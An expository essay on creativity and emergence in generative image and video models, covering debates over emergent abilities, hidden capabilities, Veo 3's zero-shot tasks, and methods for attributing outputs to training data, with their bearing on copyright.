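Whether models only recombine elements of their training data depends on what counts as an element. If the elements are pixel colours, the claim is true but uninformative, because it also holds for every digital photograph. If they are whole objects, it is false, because a model can draw an otter that matches no otter in its data. The claim is most plausible for concepts such as "otter", "blue" and "small", but it still needs qualifying. Sethi and colleagues' models drew circles larger than any in their training data, though only by a few pixels. In the grammar experiment, the training sentences never labelled the hidden symbols, so the network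 had to learn which strings belonged together, and the elements it recombined were partly a product of that learning.

The rules of combination come from several places. In Okawa and colleagues' experiment, the researchers treated shape, colour and size as separate properties and gave the model a digit for each. In a commercial system, captions help separate properties because they use "red" for cars, roses and sunsets alike. The person who writes the prompt usually chooses which concepts to combine. The model fits them together using rules it learned from its data, such as how large a camera operator should look beside a toy skyscraper. So "it only follows rules from its training" is roughly right about how the concepts are fitted together, but it leaves out the person who thought of putting a film crew and a miniature Miami in the same scene.

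If recombined work could not be new, much human work would not be new either, and neither would the products of what Boden calls combinational creativity. David Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that imagination only combines, rearranges, enlarges or shrinks what we get from experience. His example was a golden mountain, which joins two familiar ideas. He allowed one exception, which was that a person could imagine a missing shade of blue after seeing the shades on either side of it. A machine-learning researcher would call this interpolation.

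Linguists use the word "creative" even more broadly. Noam Chomsky, following Wilhelm von Humboldt, described language as making infinite use of finite means, so anyone who utters a sentence never heard before is creative in this sense. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, seems to use the word in a similar way when he presents the grammar results as an account of how generative models become creative. The results support that claim only in the linguists' sense, because a model that has learned a grammar can produce billions of new sentences without producing an interesting one.

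Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni gave people a version of the withheld-combination test in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They taught volunteers a few invented words, then asked them to follow instructions that combined the words in new ways. The volunteers were usually right but made characteristic mistakes, and a network trained specially for such tasks performed about as well. On this kind of test, then, both people and a specially trained network can recombine what they have learned.

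People probably do better outside the range of their examples. A child who can draw seven circles can presumably draw nine, whereas one of Sethi and colleagues' three models for counting failed on every number outside its training range except zero. People can also add a property that the grid never had, as Schoenberg did when he gave up the home key. Nobody can ask a model trained on shape, colour and size for transparency, because its input has no digit for it. But if every new work had to contain something that cannot be traced to earlier experience, few human artists would pass the test, and nobody could check the result, because no one can list everything a painter has seen.

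## Emergent capability and whether it explains anything

Okawa and colleagues' small model learned to draw blue triangles without having seen any, and their paper's title says that such abilities "emerge". People often use this word to suggest that a model has gone beyond its training. The word has at least four meanings, and only one rules out an explanation from training.

### Four meanings of "emergent"

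The best-known definition in machine learning comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Performance typically stays at the level of random guessing until the models reach a certain size, and then rises. For example, versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, while the 13-billion version did clearly better. Wei and colleagues trace the idea to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

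They also point out that developers do not explicitly include these tasks in training. This is separate from whether an ability jumps at a certain model size. Models might get better at solving mazes gradually as they get larger, even though nobody trained them on mazes.

Philosophers distinguish weak from strong emergence. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), Mark Bedau calls a feature of a system weakly emergent if it follows from the low-level rules but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. David Chalmers, in *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006), calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if facts about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from facts about the system's parts. He thinks consciousness is the one clear case.

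The output of a generative model cannot be strongly emergent in Chalmers's sense, because anyone with the weights, prompt, reference material and noise can compute it. Nearly every generated clip is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because nobody knows a way to get the result without running the model step by step. Tomorrow's weather is also weakly emergent, and meteorologists still think physics can explain it.

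Researchers who call an ability of an image or video model "emergent" usually mean that nobody trained the model for the task, which is also what people mean by the everyday remark "nobody taught it to do that." *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way for Google's video model Veo 3, as do most of the papers that followed up that work. The idea that abilities appear abruptly has played a smaller part in this field. As late as 2023, the main critics of abrupt emergence in language models said they knew of no sudden jumps in the abilities of vision models.

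### How a score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in capability come from the way researchers score models' answers.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.80, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right about 1% of the time (0.80²⁰). At 0.95 per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time.

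| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 | 0.004% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

A researcher who counts wrong steps sees steady improvement down the table, while one who counts only perfect answers sees almost none until accuracy on each step reaches about 90%, and then a rapid rise.

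Schaeffer and colleagues put this in terms of model size. They assume that a language model's average error per token falls smoothly as the number of weights, N, grows. The chance of getting one token right is then

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The chance of getting an answer of L tokens entirely right is roughly p(N)^L, which rises more sharply the longer the answer is. They admit that mistakes in real answers are not independent, but the formula still gives curves much like the published ones.

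Small tests can make an ability seem to emerge more suddenly than it does. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will more often than not score zero on a test of 50 questions, so it appears to lack the ability. Multiple-choice tests can also turn a small improvement into a large jump in score. If the model's probability for the right one of two answers rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its mark goes from 0 to 1, but its Brier score, here the squared gap between that probability and 1, improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

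Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic with four sizes of GPT-3. When the answers were four or five digits long, accuracy jumped with model size. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, relied on one of two all-or-nothing scores.

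Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately produced an apparent jump in ability in image networks that compress a photograph and rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the team counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild photographs suddenly.

### The dispute since 2023

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. For six tasks, they measured how much probability the models gave to the right answer, and found that it rose in small models whose test scores were still close to chance. However, they could not use this improvement to predict when the scores would rise.

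In the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, so giving 37 partial credit is of little use. He says a smoother score would be valuable if it could predict the score people care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also gives examples of emergence that changing the score does not obviously remove, such as tasks on which models get worse as they grow before suddenly getting much better.

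*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by training error instead of size. On two sets of exam-style questions, performance stayed flat until the training error fell below a threshold. This happened with accuracy and with two continuous scores, including the Brier score that Schaeffer and colleagues had recommended.

The most informative reply, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), challenges both sides. Researchers usually train one model of each size, because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models of each size that differed only in their random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between.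 A model's chance of being in the successful group rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained a single model of each size could therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so all-or-nothing marking had not created them. No model with fewer than three layers could do the task, so there was also a real threshold. But many models above this minimum still failed, so the size at which performance jumps in a particular series of models can be well above the size at which the skill becomes learnable.

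They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion weights. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models could not even answer in the right format. At 10%, only some could, and above 20% they all could. A larger model answered in the right format every time at 10%.

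A 2026 paper, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, reports that abilities appear at unpredictable moments within a single training run. It links them to the learning of sparse attention patterns, in which each position in a text draws on only a few others. The paper also describes a hypothesis for how training error can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at different times, the error averaged over all the skills will fall smoothly.

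The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden jumps in capability are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the early examples, particularly in arithmetic. But later experiments show that a better metric does not always remove the jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

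Zhao and colleagues' models of the same size differed in ability only because of the random seed. The same was true of the models that Sethi and colleagues trained to draw arrows, so the training data alone cannot explain which models succeeded.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

A model may also seem to lack an ability because the user has asked for it in the wrong way. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained a small diffusion model on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles, which were not in its training data.

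Early in training, the model answered this request with something close to one of the training classes, such as a large blue circle. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and others never did.

Park and colleagues then tried two other ways to get small blue circles from the model. In one, they exaggerated the colour in the prompt, which was given as amounts of red, green and blue, for example by changing (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). In the other, they strengthened the part of the network's internal signal that represented "blue" or "small". Both methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, and neither worked before then. By that point the model had learned to vary size and colour separately, but in some runs it never learned to use this ability in response to the ordinary prompt.

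To check this, they took the prompt-processing part of the network from the end of a successful run and inserted it into earlier versions of the same model. The earlier versions could then draw small blue circles from ordinary prompts, starting from about the same point in training as with the two other methods.

The gap between having a capability and showing it in response to ordinary prompts can be permanent. In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, a model trained without any pictures of women in hats had not learned to produce them from ordinary prompts after two million training steps, but it did produce them when Park and colleagues altered its internal signals.

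Captions can cause a similar problem. Park and colleagues asked an image model for a yellow strawberry and it drew a red one, perhaps because captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red. They imitated this by deleting the word "red" from some captions of red triangles. The more often they deleted it, the longer the model took to learn to draw blue triangles, and when they deleted it every time, the model drew red triangles even when asked for blue ones.

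Park and colleagues compare this to the distinction between competence and performance in cognitive science. A bilingual person speaking English still knows Spanish. The comparison is reasonable for their small models, where they could test each concept separately, but they say more work is needed to show how far it applies to real data. The distinction does mean that a sudden improvement between two versions of a commercial model could come from better handling of prompts, with little change in what the model can draw.

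### What Veo 3 could do

Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Veo 3 on tasks that have little to do with making films. For each task, they gave the model an image as the first frame and a written instruction, but no examples or further training, which is what "zero-shot" means in their title. For a maze, the instruction was to slide a red circle along the white path until it stopped on a green circle. Other tasks included outlining the edges in a photograph, removing a background, sorting numbers and showing how to roll a burrito.

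The researchers tried each of 62 tasks 12 times and judged the results themselves. They took any success rate above zero, even one good clip out of 12, as a sign that the model had the ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it was reliable.

Veo 3 was tested more systematically on seven further tasks. It solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released about three months earlier. When asked to line up the animals in a picture, it showed the right number in up to 93% of cases, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. It outlined objects about as well as Google's image editor Nano Banana, though not as well as software built for the purpose. In visual analogies, it could apply a change of colour or size to a new object. When the change was a reflection or rotation, it did worse than random guessing, which suggests a systematic error.

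The maze scores count a maze as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. If every maze were equally hard and every attempt independent, Veo 3's score of 78% would require a success rate of only 14% per attempt, and Veo 2's score would require about 1.5%. Each attempt also takes many moves, and one move through a wall spoils it. With ten moves per maze, raising the chance of making each move correctly from about 0.66 to 0.82 would account for the whole difference between the two models. The improvement is large either way, but it need not mean that Veo 3 gained a kind of ability that Veo 2 lacked.

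The wording of the prompt also had a strong effect. In a task to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and 64 for random patterns. Google's system uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that a language model given the picture could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or a robot navigation task on its own.

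Later tests confirm that video models can do some of these things, but not dependably. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3 on problems in 12 categories, generating six clips for each. The model could follow short paths with few branches, though not every time, and almost always failed on long paths with many turns. It could pick out a prominent object but not a tiny one. They conclude that such models are "not yet reliable" for reasoning on their own.

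Good-looking clips can hide these failures. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), the 2024 model Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for visual quality but reached the right result in only 1.6% of cases.

*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 27 tasks with realistic pictures. It multiplied a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules on the way, so a clip in which almost nothing moves gets little credit even if it breaks no rules. Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. These scores partly reflect the choice of tasks, because the team kept a task only if at least one model solved a trial version and at least one failed.

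Researchers also disagree about how video models solve problems. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that a model works through a problem frame by frame, much as a language model can reason in written steps. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that the reasoning happens mainly across the denoising steps. In a maze, several routes appear at once in the early steps, and the model drops the worse ones as the noise clears. This is consistent with how models such as Wan work, since they remove noise from all the frames together.

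A model that settles on a bad route early may not recover. A study by He and colleagues found that later steps mostly refine the first guess and seldom correct it. Generating more clips helps only up to a point. Wiedemer and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau with up to ten attempts, but *Video Models Reason Early* (2026), which studies two open models, reports that extra attempts stop helping on hard mazes.

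### The argument from emergence

One could argue from results like these that Veo 3's training does not explain why it can solve mazes, since nobody trained it to do so or foresaw that it would.

The claim that nobody trained the model for a task may accurately describe the developers' intentions but still be misleading about the data. The web contains videos of people solving mazes, editing photographs and rolling burritos, and a model trained on web video has probably seen some of them. Wiedemer and colleagues found possible evidence of the training data's influence. Veo 3 separated objects from their background better when they asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 versus 0.66), and they suggest that the widespread use of green screens may be the reason.

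Google's language model PaLM could translate, although its developers had not deliberately given it translation examples. Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster searched its training data and found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences in at least 44 languages (*Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, 2023). When they trained smaller models without such material, those models translated considerably worse, though the effect shrank as model size increased.

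What a model has to learn in training can also enable it to do a task that is missing from the data. To remove noise well, a network must detect where one object ends and the next begins, so it is less surprising that it can outline objects when asked. Park and colleagues could identify the three classes from which their model had learned to produce a small blue circle, even though its training data contained none. They could also speed up the learning by increasing the contrast between red and blue. Under Woodward's counterfactual account, this counts as using training to explain an ability that nobody trained for.

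The second premise, that nobody foresaw the ability, is often true. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Researchers later got above-chance results from a larger model of a similar design. But the developers' surprise is evidence about their theory, and an unforeseen event can still have a good explanation. Seismologists can explain an earthquake by the slow build-up of strain along a fault, though they could not have predicted the day.

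Calling Veo 3's ability to solve mazes "emergent" does not explain it. The word means only that the ability appeared suddenly or that nobody trained the model for it. The proposals about sparse attention and denoising steps come closer to an explanation because they describe a process that researchers can look for and interfere with. They concern what a network learned during training, so they are not alternatives to explaining the ability by training.

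The conclusion therefore does not follow from the premises. It would follow only if the ability were strongly emergent, and no output of a generative model is strongly emergent.

The best reply is that a theory is incomplete if it can explain abilities only after they appear. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that anyone who had a full explanation of an event beforehand could have predicted it. By that standard, nobody has a full explanation of what large models can do. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023) argues that researchers may be able to predict a larger model's average error exactly and still not know which new tasks it will solve. They often cannot break a task into simpler, predictable steps until they know how to solve it.

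Hempel and Oppenheim's standard may be too strict. Michael Scriven objected in 1959 that untreated syphilis explains a case of the brain disease paresis, because only people with untreated syphilis develop it. Doctors still could not have predicted the case, he argued, because most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues' addition models need at least three layers to learn to add longer numbers, but many three-layer models still fail. For such abilities, a theory could at most give the probability, before training, that a model will learn them.

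Even so, the reply is right that current theory falls well short of this. Nobody can yet give reliable probabilities for a large video model's next ability. He and colleagues' experiments give a partial guide, since further training on artificial puzzles improved results on realistic puzzles only as far as the artificial ones covered the skills required. But an incomplete theory of training is no reason to look for the source of an ability outside training. A leave-one-out test on videos of mazes would be the most direct way to find out whether Veo 3 learned to solve mazes from them.

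## Tracing an output back to the works it learned from

Google could run a leave-one-out test on maze videos as a group by retraining Veo 3 once without them. Finding out which individual clips mattered would require a separate training run for each clip.

*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) defines the effect of removing training example i as

Δᵢ = V(y; θ₋ᵢ) − V(y; θ)

Here y is the output we want to trace, θ is the weights learned from the full training set, and θ₋ᵢ is the weights after retraining without example i. V is any number that describes the model's behavior on y, such as its error when it removes noise from y. If Δᵢ is far from zero, example i affected that behavior. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, note that a single training run can take days or weeks and that a training set may draw on a million sources or more. Running the full test could take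 centuries of computation.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates Δᵢ from the finished model alone. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted this statistical tool to neural networks in 2017. Apart from differences in sign and scale, the score is

I(i, y) = g_yᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

The gradient gᵢ measures how the error on example i responds to a small change in each weight, and g_y does the same for V. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training error curves in each direction. Multiplying gᵢ by the inverse of H estimates how the weights would change if example i were removed from the training data, and multiplying the result by g_y estimates the resulting change in V.

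A model with a single weight shows how influence functions work. The weight that minimizes squared error on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 is their average, 3. Removing the 6 and refitting lowers the weight to 2, a change of −1. The influence function estimates this change as −0.75 without refitting. If the 6 were instead one of a thousand numbers that averaged 3, the estimate would be within about 0.1% of the true change.

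This is harder for large networks, because their training error has a far more complicated shape and H has an entry for every pair of weights. The smallest Wan model has about 1.4 billion weights, so its H would have about 2 × 10¹⁸ entries. Most practical methods therefore leave H out and compare the two gradients directly. If the gradients point the same way, a training step on the example also improves the model on the output. This comparison measures how training on the example would change the finished model, which may differ from the effect the example had during training.

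Even gradient similarity takes a lot of computation for diffusion models, which have a different gradient at each noise level. According to *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), it can take nearly as much computation as training the model.

Unlearning reverses the usual training step, so that the model gets worse at a chosen example. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) applies unlearning to the generated picture, then checks which training pictures the model handles worse as a result. This method doesn't need a gradient for each training picture, but it requires fine-tuning the model again for every output traced. *GUDA* (2026) uses unlearning to estimate the effect of removing a whole group, such as all the pictures in one artistic style.

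### Tracing motion in video

Motive, Wu and colleagues' method for video, compares gradients but gives more weight to movement. A tracking program measures how far each point travels between frames, and Motive converts these distances into weights from 0 to 1. It multiplies the model's error at each position by the weight there, then ranks the training clips by how closely their gradients match that of a query video.

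To make the computation feasible, the team used one noise level instead of many, gave every clip the same noise, and compressed each gradient from 1.4 billion numbers to 512. Compared with rankings from versions that required more computation, the rankings had a correlation of 0.66 for the single noise level and 0.75 for the compression, so a clip's exact position in the list means little. The team also had to correct for length, since longer clips otherwise ranked higher regardless of what they showed.

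Processing 10,000 clips took about 150 hours on one graphics processor. After that, each new query took under a minute. At the same rate, processing a billion clips would take 15 million hours.

To test the rankings, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the small Wan model on the tenth of the clips that ranked highest for ten kinds of movement, such as rolling, bouncing and floating. On a standard measure of movement in generated videos, this model scored 47.6%, compared with 42.0% after fine-tuning on all 10,000 clips and 41.3% after fine-tuning on a random tenth. The highest-ranked clips contained only 4.3% more movement than the lowest-ranked, so Motive was not simply ranking clips by how much movement they contained. Bouncing and floating shared more than 40% of their most influential clips, while free fall and stretching shared about 13%.

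These results show that Motive can select useful training clips. They are weaker evidence that it can trace a particular movement to its source, because the test involved a thousand clips at once. The query videos also came from a different model, Veo 3, so the rankings show which clips would help Wan produce such movements, not which clips Veo learned them from. Wan presumably learned most of what it learned about motion before fine-tuning, from clips the study did not cover. The method also does not account for classifier-free guidance, which changes how objects move in the generated video.

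### A model with removable parts

Dai and Gifford avoided approximations by building models out of parts that they could switch off. Each part is a complete diffusion model trained on only some of the data, usually about half. At every step of generation, the software gives all the parts the same noisy picture and averages their predictions. To show what the model would have produced without a certain artist's work, the software switches off every part trained on any of it and starts again from the same noise. The artist's work cannot have affected the weights of the remaining parts.

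The difficulty is to remove one artist without removing others too. Dai and Gifford give every unit of data, which may be a picture, a person or an artist, a code of 0s and 1s. A 1 in the third position means that the third part trains on that unit. Four parts allow six codes with two 1s each:

1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101, 0011

To remove the unit with the code 1100, the software switches off the first two parts. Each of the other five units has a 1 in the third or fourth position, so the model still has a part trained on it. This works whenever all the codes have the same number of 1s, because removing one unit would then also remove another only if their codes were identical.

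The number of possible codes grows very quickly with the number of parts. Twenty parts allow 184,756 codes with ten 1s each, so 20 training runs can replace almost 185,000. Most of Dai and Gifford's ensembles had 22 parts. They came close to ordinary diffusion models trained on the same pictures on FID, the usual measure of fidelity, although the ensembles trained on small sets made blurrier images.

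Averaging could bias the result in either direction. Removing a unit usually switches off half the ensemble, which may alter the picture slightly even if the unit was irrelevant. But averaging many networks also tends to suppress what only a few have learned, so an ordinary model may depend more on individual examples than an ensemble does.

Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the experiment with 1,282 ordinary models, each trained from scratch on handwritten digits. They trained one model on a full set of 256 digits, another on a full set of 1,024, and each of the rest on one of those sets with a single digit removed. Individual digits again mattered less in the larger set. This confirms the direction of the effect in ordinary networks, but only for very small sets of simple images.

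### The counterfactual radius

For every generated picture y, Dai and Gifford produced all the alternatives yᵢ that would have appeared with one unit missing. The counterfactual radius is the distance from y to the most different alternative:

R(y) = maxᵢ d(y, yᵢ)

If removing three artists in turn changed a picture by 2, 5 and 1, its radius would be 5. A small radius means that no single removal made much difference.

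They measured the distance d in two main ways, from the pixels and with OpenCLIP, a network that compares what pictures show. Their 24 ensembles learned from between 256 and 162,770 images, taken from seven public collections of digits, clothing, small photographs, faces and art. The average radius fell roughly as a power law:

R ≈ c·N^(−k)

where N is the number of training images and c and k are positive constants. If k were 0.5, for example, a training set 100 times larger would reduce the radius to a tenth. The fit had an R² of 0.85 for pixels but only 0.59 for OpenCLIP, so the size of the training set is a much rougher guide to how far the content of a picture would change. Dai and Gifford call the decline attribution decay.

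The unit was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, all the photographs of one person in six, and all the works of one artist in two. In every case the radius was smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest. The closest match to one picture from a model trained on 1,336 artworks was a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing everything by Campin changed the picture considerably. A second model was trained on 50,000 artworks. The closest match to its picture was by Thomas Jones, and removing his works left the picture almost the same.

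The result for artists is the least secure of the three because it compares only two ensembles, which were trained on different collections. The smaller collection averages fewer than two works per artist and the larger one about 24, so each removal from the larger collection took out more pictures, yet the effect was smaller.

The decline isn't due only to a single unit being a smaller share of a larger training set. Dai and Gifford checked this by dividing the digits at random into 96 groups and removing one group at a time. Each removal took away about 1% of the data, or roughly three digits out of 256 and 85 out of 8,192, and the radius still shrank as the training set grew. Removing a group made up entirely of sevens would have been a harder test, because 85 random digits will usually include every kind of digit in the normal proportions, and so will the digits left behind.

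Attribution decay also appeared in models that took text prompts or category labels, and when models made the same number of passes over small and large training sets. The text-prompted models had learned only from photographs of celebrities, so these experiments did not test what happens when a prompt names a painter and the software removes that painter's work.

### When the closest match is the wrong one

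People usually try to trace a generated picture to its source by finding the training picture it most resembles. Dai and Gifford measured how often this gives the wrong answer. They found the closest training picture, removed the unit it belonged to, and generated the picture again from the same noise. If the new picture was still closest to the removed one, the removed picture could not have been necessary for the resemblance, because the model that generated the new picture was not trained on it.

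They allowed for changes that had nothing to do with the closest match by also removing units at random. The false attribution rate is

F = p₁/p₂

where p₁ is the share of cases in which the match stays the same after they remove the matched unit, and p₂ is the share in which it stays the same after they remove a random one. If the match survived 60% of the first kind of removal and 80% of the second, F would be 0.75. In 62 ensembles trained on digits and another 62 trained on pictures of clothing, the rate rose almost steadily with the size of the training set.

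The false attribution rate uses "false" in a narrow sense. If a training set contained two scans of the same photograph in different units, a model might copy the photograph perfectly and still produce the same copy if either scan were removed from the set. The rate would count the match as wrong, even though the copy plainly came from the photograph.

Dai and Gifford trained a 20-part ensemble on digits with only black or white pixels and generated 3,731 pictures. For 14 of them, the radius was exactly zero. Removing any one of the 190 groups of about 316 digits left these pictures unchanged, so no single group was necessary for any of them.

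### From "no single work" to "no source"

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai says that a piece of data did not affect an output if removing it leaves the output unchanged. If the same is true of every piece, he says, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any of them. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* goes further, calling the models' outputs "completely unattributable".

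Suppose that any one of m training pictures, together with the rest of the training set, is enough for a model to learn to paint swimming pools in a certain style. Let the value of a training set be 1 if it includes at least one of these m pictures and 0 if it includes none. When m is 2 or more, removing a single picture leaves the value at 1, so each picture's leave-one-out effect is zero. These effects sum to zero, but removing all m pictures lowers the value to 0, and the model can no longer paint pools in that style.

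The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way to divide credit in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). Applied here, his method adds the pictures to the training set one at a time, in random order, and credits each with any increase in value when it joins. Only the first of the m pictures raises the value, and each is equally likely to be first, so each gets an average credit of 1/m.

| Interchangeable pictures | Effect of removing one | Shapley share of each | Effect of removing all |
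|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1/1,000 | 1 |

Each picture's share becomes tiny as m grows, but the shares always add up to 1. Each work can therefore matter very little, or not at all, even though the works together are fully responsible.

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Dai and Gifford base their test on David Lewis's *Causation* (1973), in which one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Suppose two marksmen fire at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Removing just one of the shots would not have saved the victim, so by this test neither marksman caused the death. Few people would conclude that nobody killed the victim. Lewis declined to judge his theory by symmetrical cases like this because he had no firm opinions about them.

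Lawyers have had to face this question because two fires sometimes merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Richard Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) proposed that something is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Each fire passes this test, as does each of the m pictures, because each would have been necessary without the others. *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, added degrees of responsibility, defined as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the factor made the difference. A picture with m − 1 substitutes has k = m − 1, so its responsibility is 1/m, the same as its Shapley share.

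The two measures sometimes disagree. If a proposal passes by 11 votes to 0, each voter's Shapley share is 1/11. Chockler and Halpern give each voter 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before that vote became decisive.

We need evidence to tell whether Dai and Gifford's models are really like the marksmen. Removing a picture may change nothing because other pictures can replace it, or because it was irrelevant from the start, as most landscapes presumably are to a generated face. The removal may also have a real effect that is too small to see. The counterfactual radius can't distinguish between these cases.

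Dai and Gifford favour the first explanation. They conjecture that the features a model needs appear many times in a large training set, so losing any one unit does little harm. If they are right, removing duplicates from the data could make outputs easier to attribute, and it should also reduce copying.

An experiment in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* supports the idea that a model's dependence on its training data shows up when larger units are removed. Dai and Gifford removed all the examples of each kind of digit or garment as one unit and compared how often the models generated that kind before and after. Most kinds became much rarer, whether the researchers switched off parts of an ensemble or retrained an ordinary model. The exception was the pullover, probably because their sorting program confused pullovers with other clothes.

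The preprint identifies removing several sources together as the missing experiment. The 2026 paper limits its claim to single units. According to that paper, other methods can still trace outputs to larger subsets, and anyone can attribute every picture correctly by treating the whole training set as one unit. The right unit may be something between an artist and the whole training set, perhaps a genre or a school of painting.

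The argument about GLUMLOT's short film shows why the choice of unit matters. If a model trained without *The Holy Mountain* produced the same short, Jodorowsky's film might still be the source of its look. The model could have learned that look from stills, trailers and music videos by directors who admired the film. The relevant test would remove all of these as well. If the short then lost its palette, the people who called it stolen would have a better case, but they would also have to explain how much of the look belonged to Jodorowsky after others had used it for fifty years.

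Shapley shares avoid the zeros of the leave-one-out test, but calculating them exactly requires a model trained on every possible combination of sources, which means over a million training runs for 20 sources. Duplicates also increase an artist's share. If two artists each upload one interchangeable picture, they each get half the credit, but if one of them uploads hers nine times, she gets nine tenths. *Integrated Influence* (2025) tries to overcome the limits of leave-one-out differently, by measuring influence relative to a baseline dataset, which raises the question of who should choose the baseline.

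### How far the finding reaches

The largest training set in the study had 162,770 images, while commercial models are trained on around a billion. An extrapolation in the preprint suggests that the average radius would be imperceptible at 100 million images. This extends the power law by a factor of more than 600 and assumes larger collections keep growing in the same way. A collection of celebrity portraits becomes more repetitive as it grows, but a collection from the web also gains rare subjects that appear in only a few pictures, and attribution may well remain possible for those.

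Dai and Gifford also acknowledge that a model trained on vast amounts of data can still produce an attributable picture, since production models occasionally make near-copies. Their power law describes averages, so it can't show that a particular picture owes nothing to a particular artist's work.

In Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, Paul Melcher, who has long worked in image licensing, objects to claims that a model could still render a famous painting after losing it. He argues that ablation removes a file, but the painting remains in reproductions, crops and descriptions elsewhere in the collection. Dai makes a similar point in Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026) when asked about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*. Dai says a model without any of Hockney's own pictures might still produce something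 like it from parodies and glimpses of the painting in other images.

This is the redundancy problem again, and it weakens the strong reading of the finding, because a model that learns a painting from parodies of it has still learned indirectly from the painting.

### What lawyers could do with it

In American copyright law, a claimant without direct proof of copying usually has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access". They compare it to clean-room evidence, citing *NEC v. Intel*. In that case, an engineer who had not seen Intel's code wrote a program for the same purpose. Its similarities to Intel's code helped persuade the court that technical constraints explained why NEC's code also resembled Intel's. If a model generates the same picture as a photograph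 it was not trained on, its output might serve as the same kind of evidence.

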